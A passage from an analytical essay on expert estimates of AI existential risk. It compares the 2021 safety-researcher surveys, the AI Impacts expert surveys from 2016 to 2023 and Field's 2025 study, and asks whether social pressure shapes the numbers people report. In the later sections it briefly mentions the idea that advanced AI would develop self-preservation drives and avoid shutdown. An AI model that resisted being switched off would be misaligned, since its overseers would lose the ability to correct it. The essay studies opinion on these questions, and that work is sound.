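Compilers also choose whom to include. *If Anyone Builds It* collects remarks only from people who had signed a 2023 statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, so the collection was unlikely to include a sceptic. The maker of a tool for searching 392 podcast episodes, mostly about AI safety, described 10% to 20% as among the lowest estimates in serious circles. Readers objected that people with lower numbers rarely appear on such podcasts and that the phrase implied they weren't serious, and the toolmaker agreed. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* handles the problem better than most because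 it groups people by their reasoning and flags those who build or fund the AI systems in question.

### Badge or belief

A person's p(doom) can indicate their group even if everyone is sincere. If nearly all safety researchers believed the probability was 20% and nearly all sceptics believed it was 1%, a listener could guess a speaker's group from the number, just as one can often guess a person's politics from their views on tax. To show that p(doom) is a mark of group membership in a stronger sense, we would need evidence that people choose their number because of what others will infer about them from it.

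Comparing a person's p(doom) with their other beliefs can give some evidence of whether the number signals group membership. Suppose someone says 90%, but puts each of Growiec and Prettner's four components at 70%. The formula gives 45%, so the 90% did not come from those beliefs. It might signal group membership, or it might be a rough intuition from someone with little practice in using probabilities. Yudkowsky thinks most people who answer the question lack that practice.

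Knowing when people change their p(doom) would also help distinguish sincere estimates from marks of group membership. A sincere estimate should respond to new evidence, whereas a mark of membership should change when someone moves to a new group, even if they have learned nothing new about AI. In practice, changing groups and seeing new evidence tend to happen together, because people who join a safety organisation also start reading what their colleagues read.

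The evidence so far is testimony from forum writers and commenters about habits they have noticed among people they know or argue with online. Most of them were already trying to persuade others to use the term or to drop it. They are well placed to notice a social custom, but none of them measured how often people raise or lower their number to fit in. Public statements don't settle the matter either. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, said that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. AI had improved enormously in those two years, but he had also become one of the best-known figures in the safety community, and we can't tell from the two numbers alone how much either change contributed.

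## Whether anonymous answers ran higher in the 2021 surveys

Two surveys of AI safety researchers appeared a week apart in June 2021, both without respondents' names. The mean probability of catastrophe was about 40% in one and 23% in the other. The surveys are too old to show what researchers believe now, but they remain useful because several people who ran or answered them openly discussed whether social pressure had affected the estimates.

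### The suspicion that people were holding back

The survey with the higher mean grew out of an argument about a report that Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of safety work, shared in April 2021. The report put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that this was far too confident that things would go well. He also complained more broadly that effective altruists had a habit of "low-balling" AI risk in public. His examples included the 1% to 10% range from 80,000 Hours and a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which gave "at least 10%" as the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years. A lower bound is easier to defend,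 but readers who see only that number tend to remember it as the estimate.

Bensinger thought that someone who calls a strange new danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. Pessimists might also fear starting a panic or being blamed for one, or might want to avoid the work of answering critics.

Some of his other explanations don't involve misreporting. People who are optimistic about AI may also be optimistic about public debate, and so publish more. Chance could matter too. If the first person to publish an estimate happened to be an optimist, other optimists might feel encouraged to speak and pessimists might not. As in Granovetter's threshold model, published estimates would then run low even though each was sincere.

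Carlsmith replied that people can also exaggerate a risk for the sake of caution, and that he had tried to avoid both mistakes. He had consulted specialists, and what he knew of opinion outside MIRI did not fit Bensinger's description well. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. The increase could mean that he had been holding back earlier or that he had since changed his mind.

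In 2017, Bensinger wrote that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical safety problems above 10%. Rohin Shah offered to bet that this was false, and Bensinger ran a survey to test the claim.

### What the surveys asked and found

In May 2021 Bensinger invited about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They came from MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), among others. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended.

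In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett reported on a survey they ran in August 2020. They invited 135 researchers and received 75 replies. They mainly wanted to know which kinds of catastrophe researchers found most likely, but they also asked for the probability of any existential catastrophe due to AI. Clarke gave the answers to that question in a comment on Bensinger's survey.

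| Question | Replies | Mean (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger: too little technical safety research | 44 | 30 | 20 |
| Bensinger: AI systems not doing what deployers intended | 44 | 40 | 30 |
| Clarke: existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 75 | 23 | 10 |
| Clarke: the same, within 50 years | 75 | 12 | 5 |

Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who said they worked at one of Bensinger's five organisations, 11 (58%) put the first probability above 10%, well short of the 80% he had predicted. Public estimates may still have understated what researchers believed.

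Respondents were also very unsure of their answers. Clarke and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die). The median was 2, so respondents could have shifted their answers considerably without being dishonest.

### A respondent who noticed their own numbers falling

One respondent to the 2020 survey said they had twice talked about AI with people who they thought would be put off by high probabilities. Afterwards they noticed that they had given uncharacteristically low numbers, although they hadn't meant to. They acknowledged that anyone's estimates vary from one occasion to the next, but thought that a strong trend in one direction suggested bias.

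These estimates were about when transformative AI would arrive, not how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The same thing could easily happen with p(doom), since a sceptical listener may find either claim outlandish, but the testimony does not show that it did.

The same person had felt uneasy while filling in the 2020 survey, even though they believed it was anonymous. They worried about making themselves or the community look weird. They wanted to answer 65% on questions where they expected many reputable effective altruists to say only 10%, and they gave their real numbers despite the worry.

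This is one person's recollection, offered in support of a hypothesis they already found plausible. It does suggest that anonymity may not remove all pressure, since a more timid respondent with the same beliefs might have written 30%. The guess about other people's answers was also nearly right, as the median for existential catastrophe was 10%. This person may have read their colleagues correctly, or some of those colleagues may have felt the same unease and given in to it.

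### Aird's objection

If people understate the risk in public, anonymous surveys should generally produce higher numbers than attributed estimates. Michael Aird, who had compiled a database of published estimates, pointed out that Bensinger's survey fitted this pattern but that three earlier anonymous surveys gave notably lower results for similar questions. One was the 2020 survey. The other two, which Aird lists at 5% each, were a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, which asked about extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100, and a 2017 survey of AI experts, which asked about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes. Aird thought that dismissing the low results as noise looked like patching up the theory after the fact.

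The respondent who had noticed their own estimates falling replied that 2008 was a long time ago and that the experts in the 2017 survey reasoned quite differently from effective altruists, which left the 2020 survey as the only relevant counterexample. Perhaps that survey had reached more people without much expertise, who deferred to what they took to be the expert consensus. If experts had been understating the risk in public, these people would sincerely hold estimates that were too low.

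Kuran and Sunstein describe the same process at Love Canal, where one person's insincere statement became another's evidence. This process could well occur among safety researchers. But anyone who accepts this reply must give up the original test, because both low and high anonymous answers would then be consistent with pressure.

Aird's database also allows a rough comparison with attributed estimates. The version from May 2020, three months before Clarke's survey, lists six people who had given a number for AI under their own names: James Fodor (0.05%), Shah (about 5%), Toby Ord and Paul Christiano (about 10% each), Stuart Armstrong (between 33% and 50%), and Buck Shlegeris (50%). The six estimates have a median of 10% and a mean of roughly 20%, compared with 10% and 23% for the anonymous answers in Clarke's survey.

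The close match is partly luck, since there are only six people and they were not estimating the same thing. For example, Fodor considered only one route to catastrophe over the next 100 years, while Christiano estimated how much of the future's expected value would be lost. Still, Clarke's survey gives little sign that anonymous answers ran higher than these public statements, whereas Bensinger's survey shows a large gap.

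### How much MIRI accounts for

Bensinger's respondents included more people from MIRI, who were by far the most pessimistic. He announced the survey in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, where he later gave the mean answers for each organisation.

| Organisation | Too little safety research (%) | AI not doing what deployers intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 70 | 80 |
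| CHAI or Berkeley | 39 | 39 |
| Open Philanthropy | 16 | 35 |
| FHI | 19 | 27 |
| OpenAI | 13 | 21 |

Only 27 people named an affiliation, so each mean is based on few answers. Five of the 27 (19%) worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 (2%) in Clarke's survey.

We can estimate how much this matters for the second question. The people who named an organisation other than MIRI had a mean of about 28%. Combining the two groups in the proportions of Bensinger's survey gives

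0.19 × 80 + 0.81 × 28 ≈ 38%

If only 2% had come from MIRI, as in Clarke's survey, the mean would have been

0.02 × 80 + 0.98 × 28 ≈ 29%

MIRI's larger share therefore accounts for about 9 points, which leaves a gap of 6 between this group and Clarke's 23%.

But this calculation leaves out the 17 people who named no affiliation, whose mean was about 45%. Removing only the five known MIRI employees from the full survey lowers the mean from 40% to about 35%. Some of the 17 may also have worked at MIRI. If about five did, and their average matched that of their declared colleagues, that would be enough to explain the group's high mean. We can't determine from the published affiliations whether this happened.

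MIRI respondents account for much less of the difference in medians. In Bensinger's survey, the median was 26% among people who named another organisation and 30% overall, compared with 10% in Clarke's. Clarke and colleagues didn't invite OpenAI, but that doesn't explain the gap either. OpenAI's respondents had the lowest mean in Bensinger's survey, so leaving them out would have raised his overall mean.

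People who think catastrophe is likely have an obvious reason to join MIRI, so the differences between organisations are not in themselves evidence of pressure. The same kind of selection affects the field as a whole. A commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* objected that citing such a survey without a caveat is like citing a poll of philosophers of religion about whether God exists.

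It isn't obvious how to correct for who chooses to join the field. A commenter in the discussion of Carlsmith's report pointed out that if everyone's estimate contains random error, the people who join will tend to be those whose estimates are too high, so the field will overestimate the risk. But if some people are quicker to recognise a real danger, they will join early and be more accurate than everyone else.

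### What onlookers expected

Before publishing the results, Bensinger invited readers to predict them. Four of the five people who predicted the mean answer to his first question guessed too low. Aird expected 14%, but the mean was 30%. He wrote under *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* that he expected MIRI's mean to be around 40% and everyone else's around 7%. The actual means were 70% and 19%. Another forecaster guessed the mean for each of the five organisations on both questions, and all ten guesses were too low.

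The forecasters' mistake resembles pluralistic ignorance. If researchers with high estimates rarely publish them, even well-informed readers will underestimate how worried those researchers are. But the forecasters would have made the same mistake if the survey had attracted unusually pessimistic people. The forecaster who was wrong ten times blamed their own relative optimism. Bensinger, who had spent years talking to people at these organisations, made the opposite mistake.

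Aird's own answer to the first question was about 4%, though he expected much higher answers from respondents he thought knew more than he did. He said he also deferred to people outside the field. Deference to outsiders can therefore keep an estimate low even if the respondent has no fear of looking odd, and an anonymous survey that asks for a single number can't detect it. One commenter suggested asking for two numbers, one based only on the respondent's own reasoning and one that accounts for what others think.

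### The answer scale and the wording

Bensinger let people give any number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list of 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen of them were below 10%, and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that so many fine gradations at the low end made low answers look normal. Listing the lowest numbers first might also have anchored people to them, although he doubted that this mattered much.

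The gaps between the options can't have caused the difference by themselves. Above 10% the options were five points apart, so choosing the nearest one changed an answer by at most 2.5 points. Any larger effect would have to come from respondents taking the list as a hint about which answers were reasonable. Someone with no firm opinion might choose an option near the middle of the list, which was 20%. This could have raised some answers and lowered others. To measure the effect, the organisers would have had to give the list to a random half of the respondents and a blank box to the rest, which neither survey did.

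The wording ought to have made Clarke's result higher. Bensinger asked about particular causes, while Clarke and colleagues asked about any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently, including one caused by war or deliberate misuse. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* complained that the question even combined the risks of using AI too much and too little. The survey's organisers agreed that it did and said they should have made this clearer.

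Clarke suspected that some respondents had skipped the definitions and taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction. He also thought that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than a catastrophe, although the two phrases were supposed to mean much the same. Comments from Bensinger's respondents support him. One person who answered 20% to both questions was unsure whether to count a wonderful future that could have been far better still, and chose a compromise figure. Another gave 50% for the second question but said the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. That 35-point difference, about twice the gap between the two surveys' means, comes from how the question was read and not from whether the answer was anonymous.

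### A survey author with known views

Bensinger worked at MIRI, and just before sending out the survey he had publicly argued that the risk was high. He warned that respondents who had followed the discussion might have anchored on it or wanted to give answers he would approve of. Some respondents also gave him their names, which he removed before publishing the data. Their estimates were therefore not strictly private, because he could see who had given them. Any pressure they felt from him would have been toward higher estimates.

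Bensinger's views may also have influenced who replied. He checked whether MIRI employees had been especially keen and found only a small difference, since they made up about 15% of the people invited and 19% of those who named an affiliation. That doesn't rule out a higher response rate among pessimists elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) describes a similar weakness in earlier surveys of AI experts, where people who thought the whole issue was stupid might not have bothered to reply. Bensinger's response rate was 38%, against 56% for Clarke's survey. If the 73 people who didn't answer him would have averaged 10%, the mean for everyone he invited would have been

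(44 × 40 + 73 × 10) / 117 ≈ 21%

which is slightly below Clarke's result. The 10% is invented, but it shows that non-response alone could account for the whole gap.

Aird said he would not have expected Bensinger's involvement to have such a large effect, and guessed that several smaller influences had combined. Clarke also favoured a combination of causes: chance, the wording, Bensinger's known views and the number of MIRI respondents.

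Measuring reputational pressure directly would require asking the same people for the same estimate both anonymously and by name, and neither survey did this. Comparing different people can reveal pressure only if its effect is larger than the effects of everything else that varies. These surveys suggest that those other effects are large, because their means differed by 17 points and their medians by 20 without any deliberate difference in anonymity. If researchers habitually lowered their public estimates by five points, this comparison would not detect it. A much larger gap, with most researchers privately believing 40% and publicly saying 5%, would be easier to detect. Clarke's median of 10% counts against that scenario, unless many respondents felt the pressure even when they thought they were anonymous.

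## Surveys of thousands of AI researchers, 2023 to 2026

The 2021 surveys received about 120 replies, all from people who had chosen to work on AI risk. Most AI researchers entered the field for other reasons, so their answers are better evidence of opinion outside the safety community. The main source of these answers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

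### What the 2023 survey asked

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 of them (15%) replied.

Survey respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%.

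At the end of the survey, each person also answered one of three more direct questions, which AI Impacts assigned at random. All three asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a deadline.

| Cause named | Deadline | Replies | Median (%) | Gave 10% or more (%) |
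|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5 | 47 |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10 | 51 |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5 | 41 |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the question about control should not have produced the highest median. But the difference is smaller than it looks. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10%. It is 5% when 47% of respondents say 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do. That difference of four percentage points doubled the median, and it could be due to chance in samples of this size.

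The format of the question had a larger effect on the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the version of the direct question that asks about AI advances and sets no deadline. That is 7 points above the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes, even though that category is broader and respondents rating it were told to assume that very powerful AI would arrive. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably leaves less for the worst one. Since AI Impacts put the direct question to a random half of the same people, neither their beliefs nor their anonymity can explain the gap.

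The answers also do not show how likely respondents think literal extinction is. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote in 2025 to answer critics of the survey, acknowledges that some respondents wrote in other disasters and that extinction itself may account for only a small share of the probability they gave.

### Objections to the questions and the funders

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but later regretted it.

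Dietterich's criticism of the assumption is fair for the question on long-run outcomes. Someone who thinks such machines have a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 6% chance of ending in disaster if they do, would answer 6% even though they put the overall risk at 3%. But the three direct questions don't include the assumption, and their medians were no lower. The assumption may still have influenced those answers, because respondents had seen it earlier in the survey.

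He also argued that asking about extinction in this way makes it seem a real prospect. AI Impacts defends its questions mainly by pointing out that four differently worded versions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. But all four mention extinction and ask for a probability, so comparing them can't show whether people would have thought of extinction unprompted. Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question with the 100-year deadline, which some critics took to mean that the rest had skipped it. AI Impacts explains that the others received a different version, and that at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each kind of question.

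Other critics pointed to the survey's links with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for it. Much of the money went to paying respondents $50 each so that people without strong views would take part. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. This reasonably answers the charge that the funders influenced the results, but it doesn't rule out selection. People who already share a funder's outlook will choose, without any pressure, to study questions that interest them both. That could explain why the survey asks about extinction, but not why so many researchers with no tie to the funders gave 5% or more.

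### Who replied

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the 2023 question before the event began. The paper attributes the gap between the audience and the AI researchers partly to self-selection, but also to changes in the wording and answer format and more than two years of progress in AI.

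AI Impacts tried to prevent this kind of selection by describing the survey's topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and such people are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote concern about the subject.

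A less reassuring interpretation of the same result is that people simply write 5% when they mean "unlikely". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers first showed college graduates the odds of some rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000), and then had them state the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those from people who had given a percentage. Grace doubts that the AI researchers made the same mistake. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Her argument is a reason to doubt that the respondents' real estimates were tiny, but someone whose real estimate was 2% could easily have written 5%.

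The 85% who did not reply are harder to assess. Grace knows of a few who, like Dietterich, refused because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely. We can check whether that would matter. Ten percent of the non-respondents is 8.5% of everyone invited. Suppose all of them would have put extremely bad outcomes below 5%, and that everyone else resembles the respondents, 58% of whom put them at 5% or more. The share of all invited researchers at 5% or more would then be

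0.58 × (100 − 8.5) ≈ 53%

The median would still be 5%, but only just. It would drop below 5% if more than about 16% of non-respondents had refused for this reason.

Differences in who replied could also have lowered the results slightly. People who took their first degree in Asia tended to give higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, but they replied at 84% of the average rate.

### Probability and chief worry

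In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked 4,260 AI researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", according to Tech Brew (2025). RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account, says the replies told "a very different story" from the idea that the field is fixated on existential risk. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post, reports that 3% named existential risk.

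That headline misreads the result, because a person can take a risk seriously without naming it as their biggest worry. A tenant might think their building has a 5% chance of burning down one day, yet worry most about the damp in their flat because it is already there and they have to deal with it every winter.

We can do the same with numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 90% chance of flooding elections with convincing lies and a 5% chance of causing extinction. If the researcher regards extinction as ten times as bad, and counts the harm from the lies as 1, the expected harms are

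lies: 0.90 × 1 = 0.9
extinction: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

so the lies come first. The two are equal when extinction is 18 times as bad. Most people would presumably say that it is far worse than that, so a researcher who worried strictly in proportion to expected harm would usually name extinction. The 3% therefore does tell us something, which is that few researchers decide what to worry about in this way. They may give more weight to harms that are close, familiar or within their power to prevent.

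The 2023 survey found the same pattern within a single group of respondents. AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues also ranked the scenarios by extreme concern alone, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh. Yet 38% of respondents gave extremely bad long-run outcomes a probability of at least 10%. If the UCL sample held similar views, fewer than one in ten of those with estimates that high would have named existential risk as their main worry.

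AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey for a response rate of only 4%, for choosing its population in a way that outsiders can't check, and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts has an interest in the comparison, but a low response rate is a weakness in both surveys. Even a large error would hardly change the main finding, because most researchers would still have named something else if the true share were 9% instead of 3%.

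The UCL team believes that outsiders misunderstand what researchers think. In a remark quoted by Tech Brew, the team says that researchers' wide range of views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". If researchers rely on the same voices to judge what their colleagues think, they may overestimate how many of them worry most about extinction, which would be pluralistic ignorance. The UCL question asked researchers only about their own worries, so the answers don't show whether they make this mistake.

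### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures are still the usual benchmark. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared them with the answers 241 language models gave to the same question. The paper warns that the models' answers are not independent judgments, because they probably reflect training data that include published polls of experts.

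Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In 2023 AI Impacts asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those respondents, 35% chose "somewhat slower" or "much slower", 27% chose the current speed and 39% preferred faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but AI Impacts also did not offer stopping as an answer, and it told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Someone might prefer slower progress everywhere but oppose a slowdown that their competitors could ignore.

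Neither result measures researchers' p(doom). A researcher might want to slow AI development because of job losses or cyberattacks but think extinction very unlikely. Another might put the risk of extinction at 20% but oppose slowing down for fear that a less careful developer would take the lead.

A Delphi study, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds, did ask for probabilities. MIT Sloan describes its participants as 272 international experts. University of Queensland (2026) reports that they gave five of the 24 risk categories they considered a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes, even if people adopted pragmatic safeguards over the next five years. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the 2023 median of 5%, because the study's harms included financial losses and authoritarian takeover, so its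 catastrophes need not be existential. The method is also a poor way to detect social influence, because showing experts the group's answers encourages them to defer to one another.

People have also become willing to express concern under their own names. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, which is a remedy for pluralistic ignorance. A joint statement also makes it easier for people with high thresholds to speak, since nobody has to go first. But the signatories asked for the ability to slow down and gave no probability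 of catastrophe, so we can't compare the statement with the anonymous estimates.

### Whether anonymous answers moved in 2023

The 2022 wave of the Expert Survey ended in early August. ChatGPT appeared that November, and in 2023 two widely publicised open letters made it far more respectable to talk about extinction from AI. AI Impacts ran the next wave in October 2023, so the two waves show what AI researchers said anonymously before and after this change.

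| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes (%) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean probability of extremely bad outcomes (%) | – | 14 | 9 |
| Gave extremely bad outcomes 10% or more (%) | – | 48 | 38 |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority (%) | 49 | 68 | 70 |

AI Impacts asked two direct questions in both 2022 and 2023, and the median answers also stayed the same, at 5% for the question about AI advances and 10% for the one about loss of control. Michael Aird listed the 2016 survey under 2017 when he objected that anonymous estimates were too low to fit the theory that people were holding back.

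The mean of AI researchers' anonymous estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe fell by 5 points, whereas it should have risen if they had deferred to the famous scientists who spoke out in 2023. This is evidence against an informational cascade across the whole field that year, although some researchers could have deferred while others became less worried, enough to hide it in the mean. Support for safety research rose sharply, but nearly all of the increase came before 2023.

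The letters may have made it safe for researchers to voice worries they already held, or researchers may not have been hiding their views at all. The flat medians fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, we would need estimates that the same researchers gave under their own names before and after the letters.

The median is also a coarse measure here. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more and 38% gave them 10% or more, so the middle respondent could become noticeably more or less worried while the median stayed between 5% and 10%. The mean fell while the median did not change, which shows that opinions, or at least answers, changed.

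Some of that fall may come from who finished the survey. In 2022 only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question about long-run outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 a year later. If the missing 179 people were less worried than the others, the 2022 mean was too high. But even if all of them would have answered 0%, the mean would have been

(559 × 14 + 179 × 0) / 738 ≈ 10.6%

which is still above 9%. Missing answers can therefore account for at most about 3.4 of the 5 points.

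The 2023 wave also drew on six publications and conferences instead of two. This probably mattered little, since respondents from the original two conferences held very similar views to the full sample. Small samples are a bigger problem for the direct questions, which only 149 and 162 people answered in 2022. Anonymous medians can also differ for no obvious reason. For example, Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of researchers from the same two conferences in which the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 2%.

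Progress in AI is the hardest of these influences to separate from the change in public debate. Between the two waves, the year by which respondents as a group expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Having less time to prepare might have made them more worried. Using ChatGPT might have reassured others, who found that a powerful system could be helpful and fairly easy to direct. Either effect could have hidden a response to the open letters. Surveying the same people repeatedly would remove the changes in the sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* does this with a panel whose expectations of AI's impact rose between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Repeated surveys would still not separate new evidence from social influence, because both reach the panel at the same time.

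Respondents may also have felt pressure over their answers. AI Impacts publishes the data without names, but it emailed people individually and paid them for replying, so a nervous respondent might have wondered who would see their answers. If such nervousness were common, junior researchers, who have more to lose, would probably have given different estimates from senior ones. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect.

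The survey's most direct evidence about the social climate is how researchers explained other people's fears. In 2023, 55% of the respondents who received the question said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. The figure was 59% in 2022, so it changed little in the year of the open letters. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents put extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. If the 55% is typical of the whole sample, at least 13% of respondents gave such an estimate while also attributing other people's concerns largely to misunderstanding. A researcher who expects that reaction from colleagues has a reason to keep a high estimate private. However, the question referred only to "people's concerns", and many respondents may have been thinking of the general public.

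## Why rival groups of experts keep different estimates

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that among 111 AI experts, those who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. AI researchers who blame other people's fears on misunderstanding imply the opposite, that anyone who knew more would worry less.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Academics made up 66% of the respondents, people in industry 16% and safety researchers 9%. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. To write the questions, Field used a language model to search 42 interviews with AI experts for the main objections to worrying about AI, then turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each statement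 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agreed (%) | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
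| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

People who agreed with one of the last three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field says they see AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software. People in a second cluster see future AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a program.

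Agreement with the first statement is less of a consensus than it looks, though Field puts it at 78% in the abstract and treats it as common ground. Since 77% agreed with it and 43% thought the risks overstated, at least 20% must have held both views. The two are compatible, because someone can think researchers should worry about a 1% risk and also think that talk of 20% is exaggerated.

### Knowing the term and believing the claim

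Field also asked how well people knew terms from safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals. Avoiding shutdown is the usual example, because a system can achieve almost nothing once someone switches it off. The abstract reports that only 21% of respondents had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard of it.

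People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, which would mean that learning the arguments makes people worried. But worried people may also seek the arguments out, or knowing the vocabulary may be a sign of belonging to a group.

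In a small experiment that bears on the first possibility, Field had each respondent read one of four passages and then rate the statements again. Three passages were warnings about powerful technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The test was weak because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per passage. Some readers understood the argument well enough but rejected it. One complained that the passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

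If worried people seek out the arguments, very few of them would be enough to produce the correlation. The safety researchers' mean ratings are all whole numbers of sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. From those means, being a safety researcher has a correlation of about −0.4 with thinking the risks overstated. Suppose it has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term, and that among everyone else knowing the term makes no difference. The overall correlation would then be

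−0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2

which is nearly all of what Field found. People who join a safety fellowship were probably worried already, and they learn the terms there. A researcher who decided years ago that the whole subject was nonsense has no reason to learn them.

The third possibility is harder to test with these data, because Field asked whether people knew the name of an idea, not whether they understood it. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most barely knew the term for the argument. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than others to expect such drives, but far less likely to call the risks overstated. They differed from the others more in their vocabulary and their view of the risks than on this particular premise, as we would expect if the vocabulary were partly a sign of group membership. But they also differed sharply on whether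 people could switch off a misbehaving AI, which is a disagreement about substance. Every specialism also has its own terms, so not knowing them need not reflect group loyalty. The safety researchers, for example, were less familiar than the others with Markov random fields, a tool from statistics. A better survey would describe each idea without naming it and ask respondents to give the argument for it.

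### A tournament to change minds

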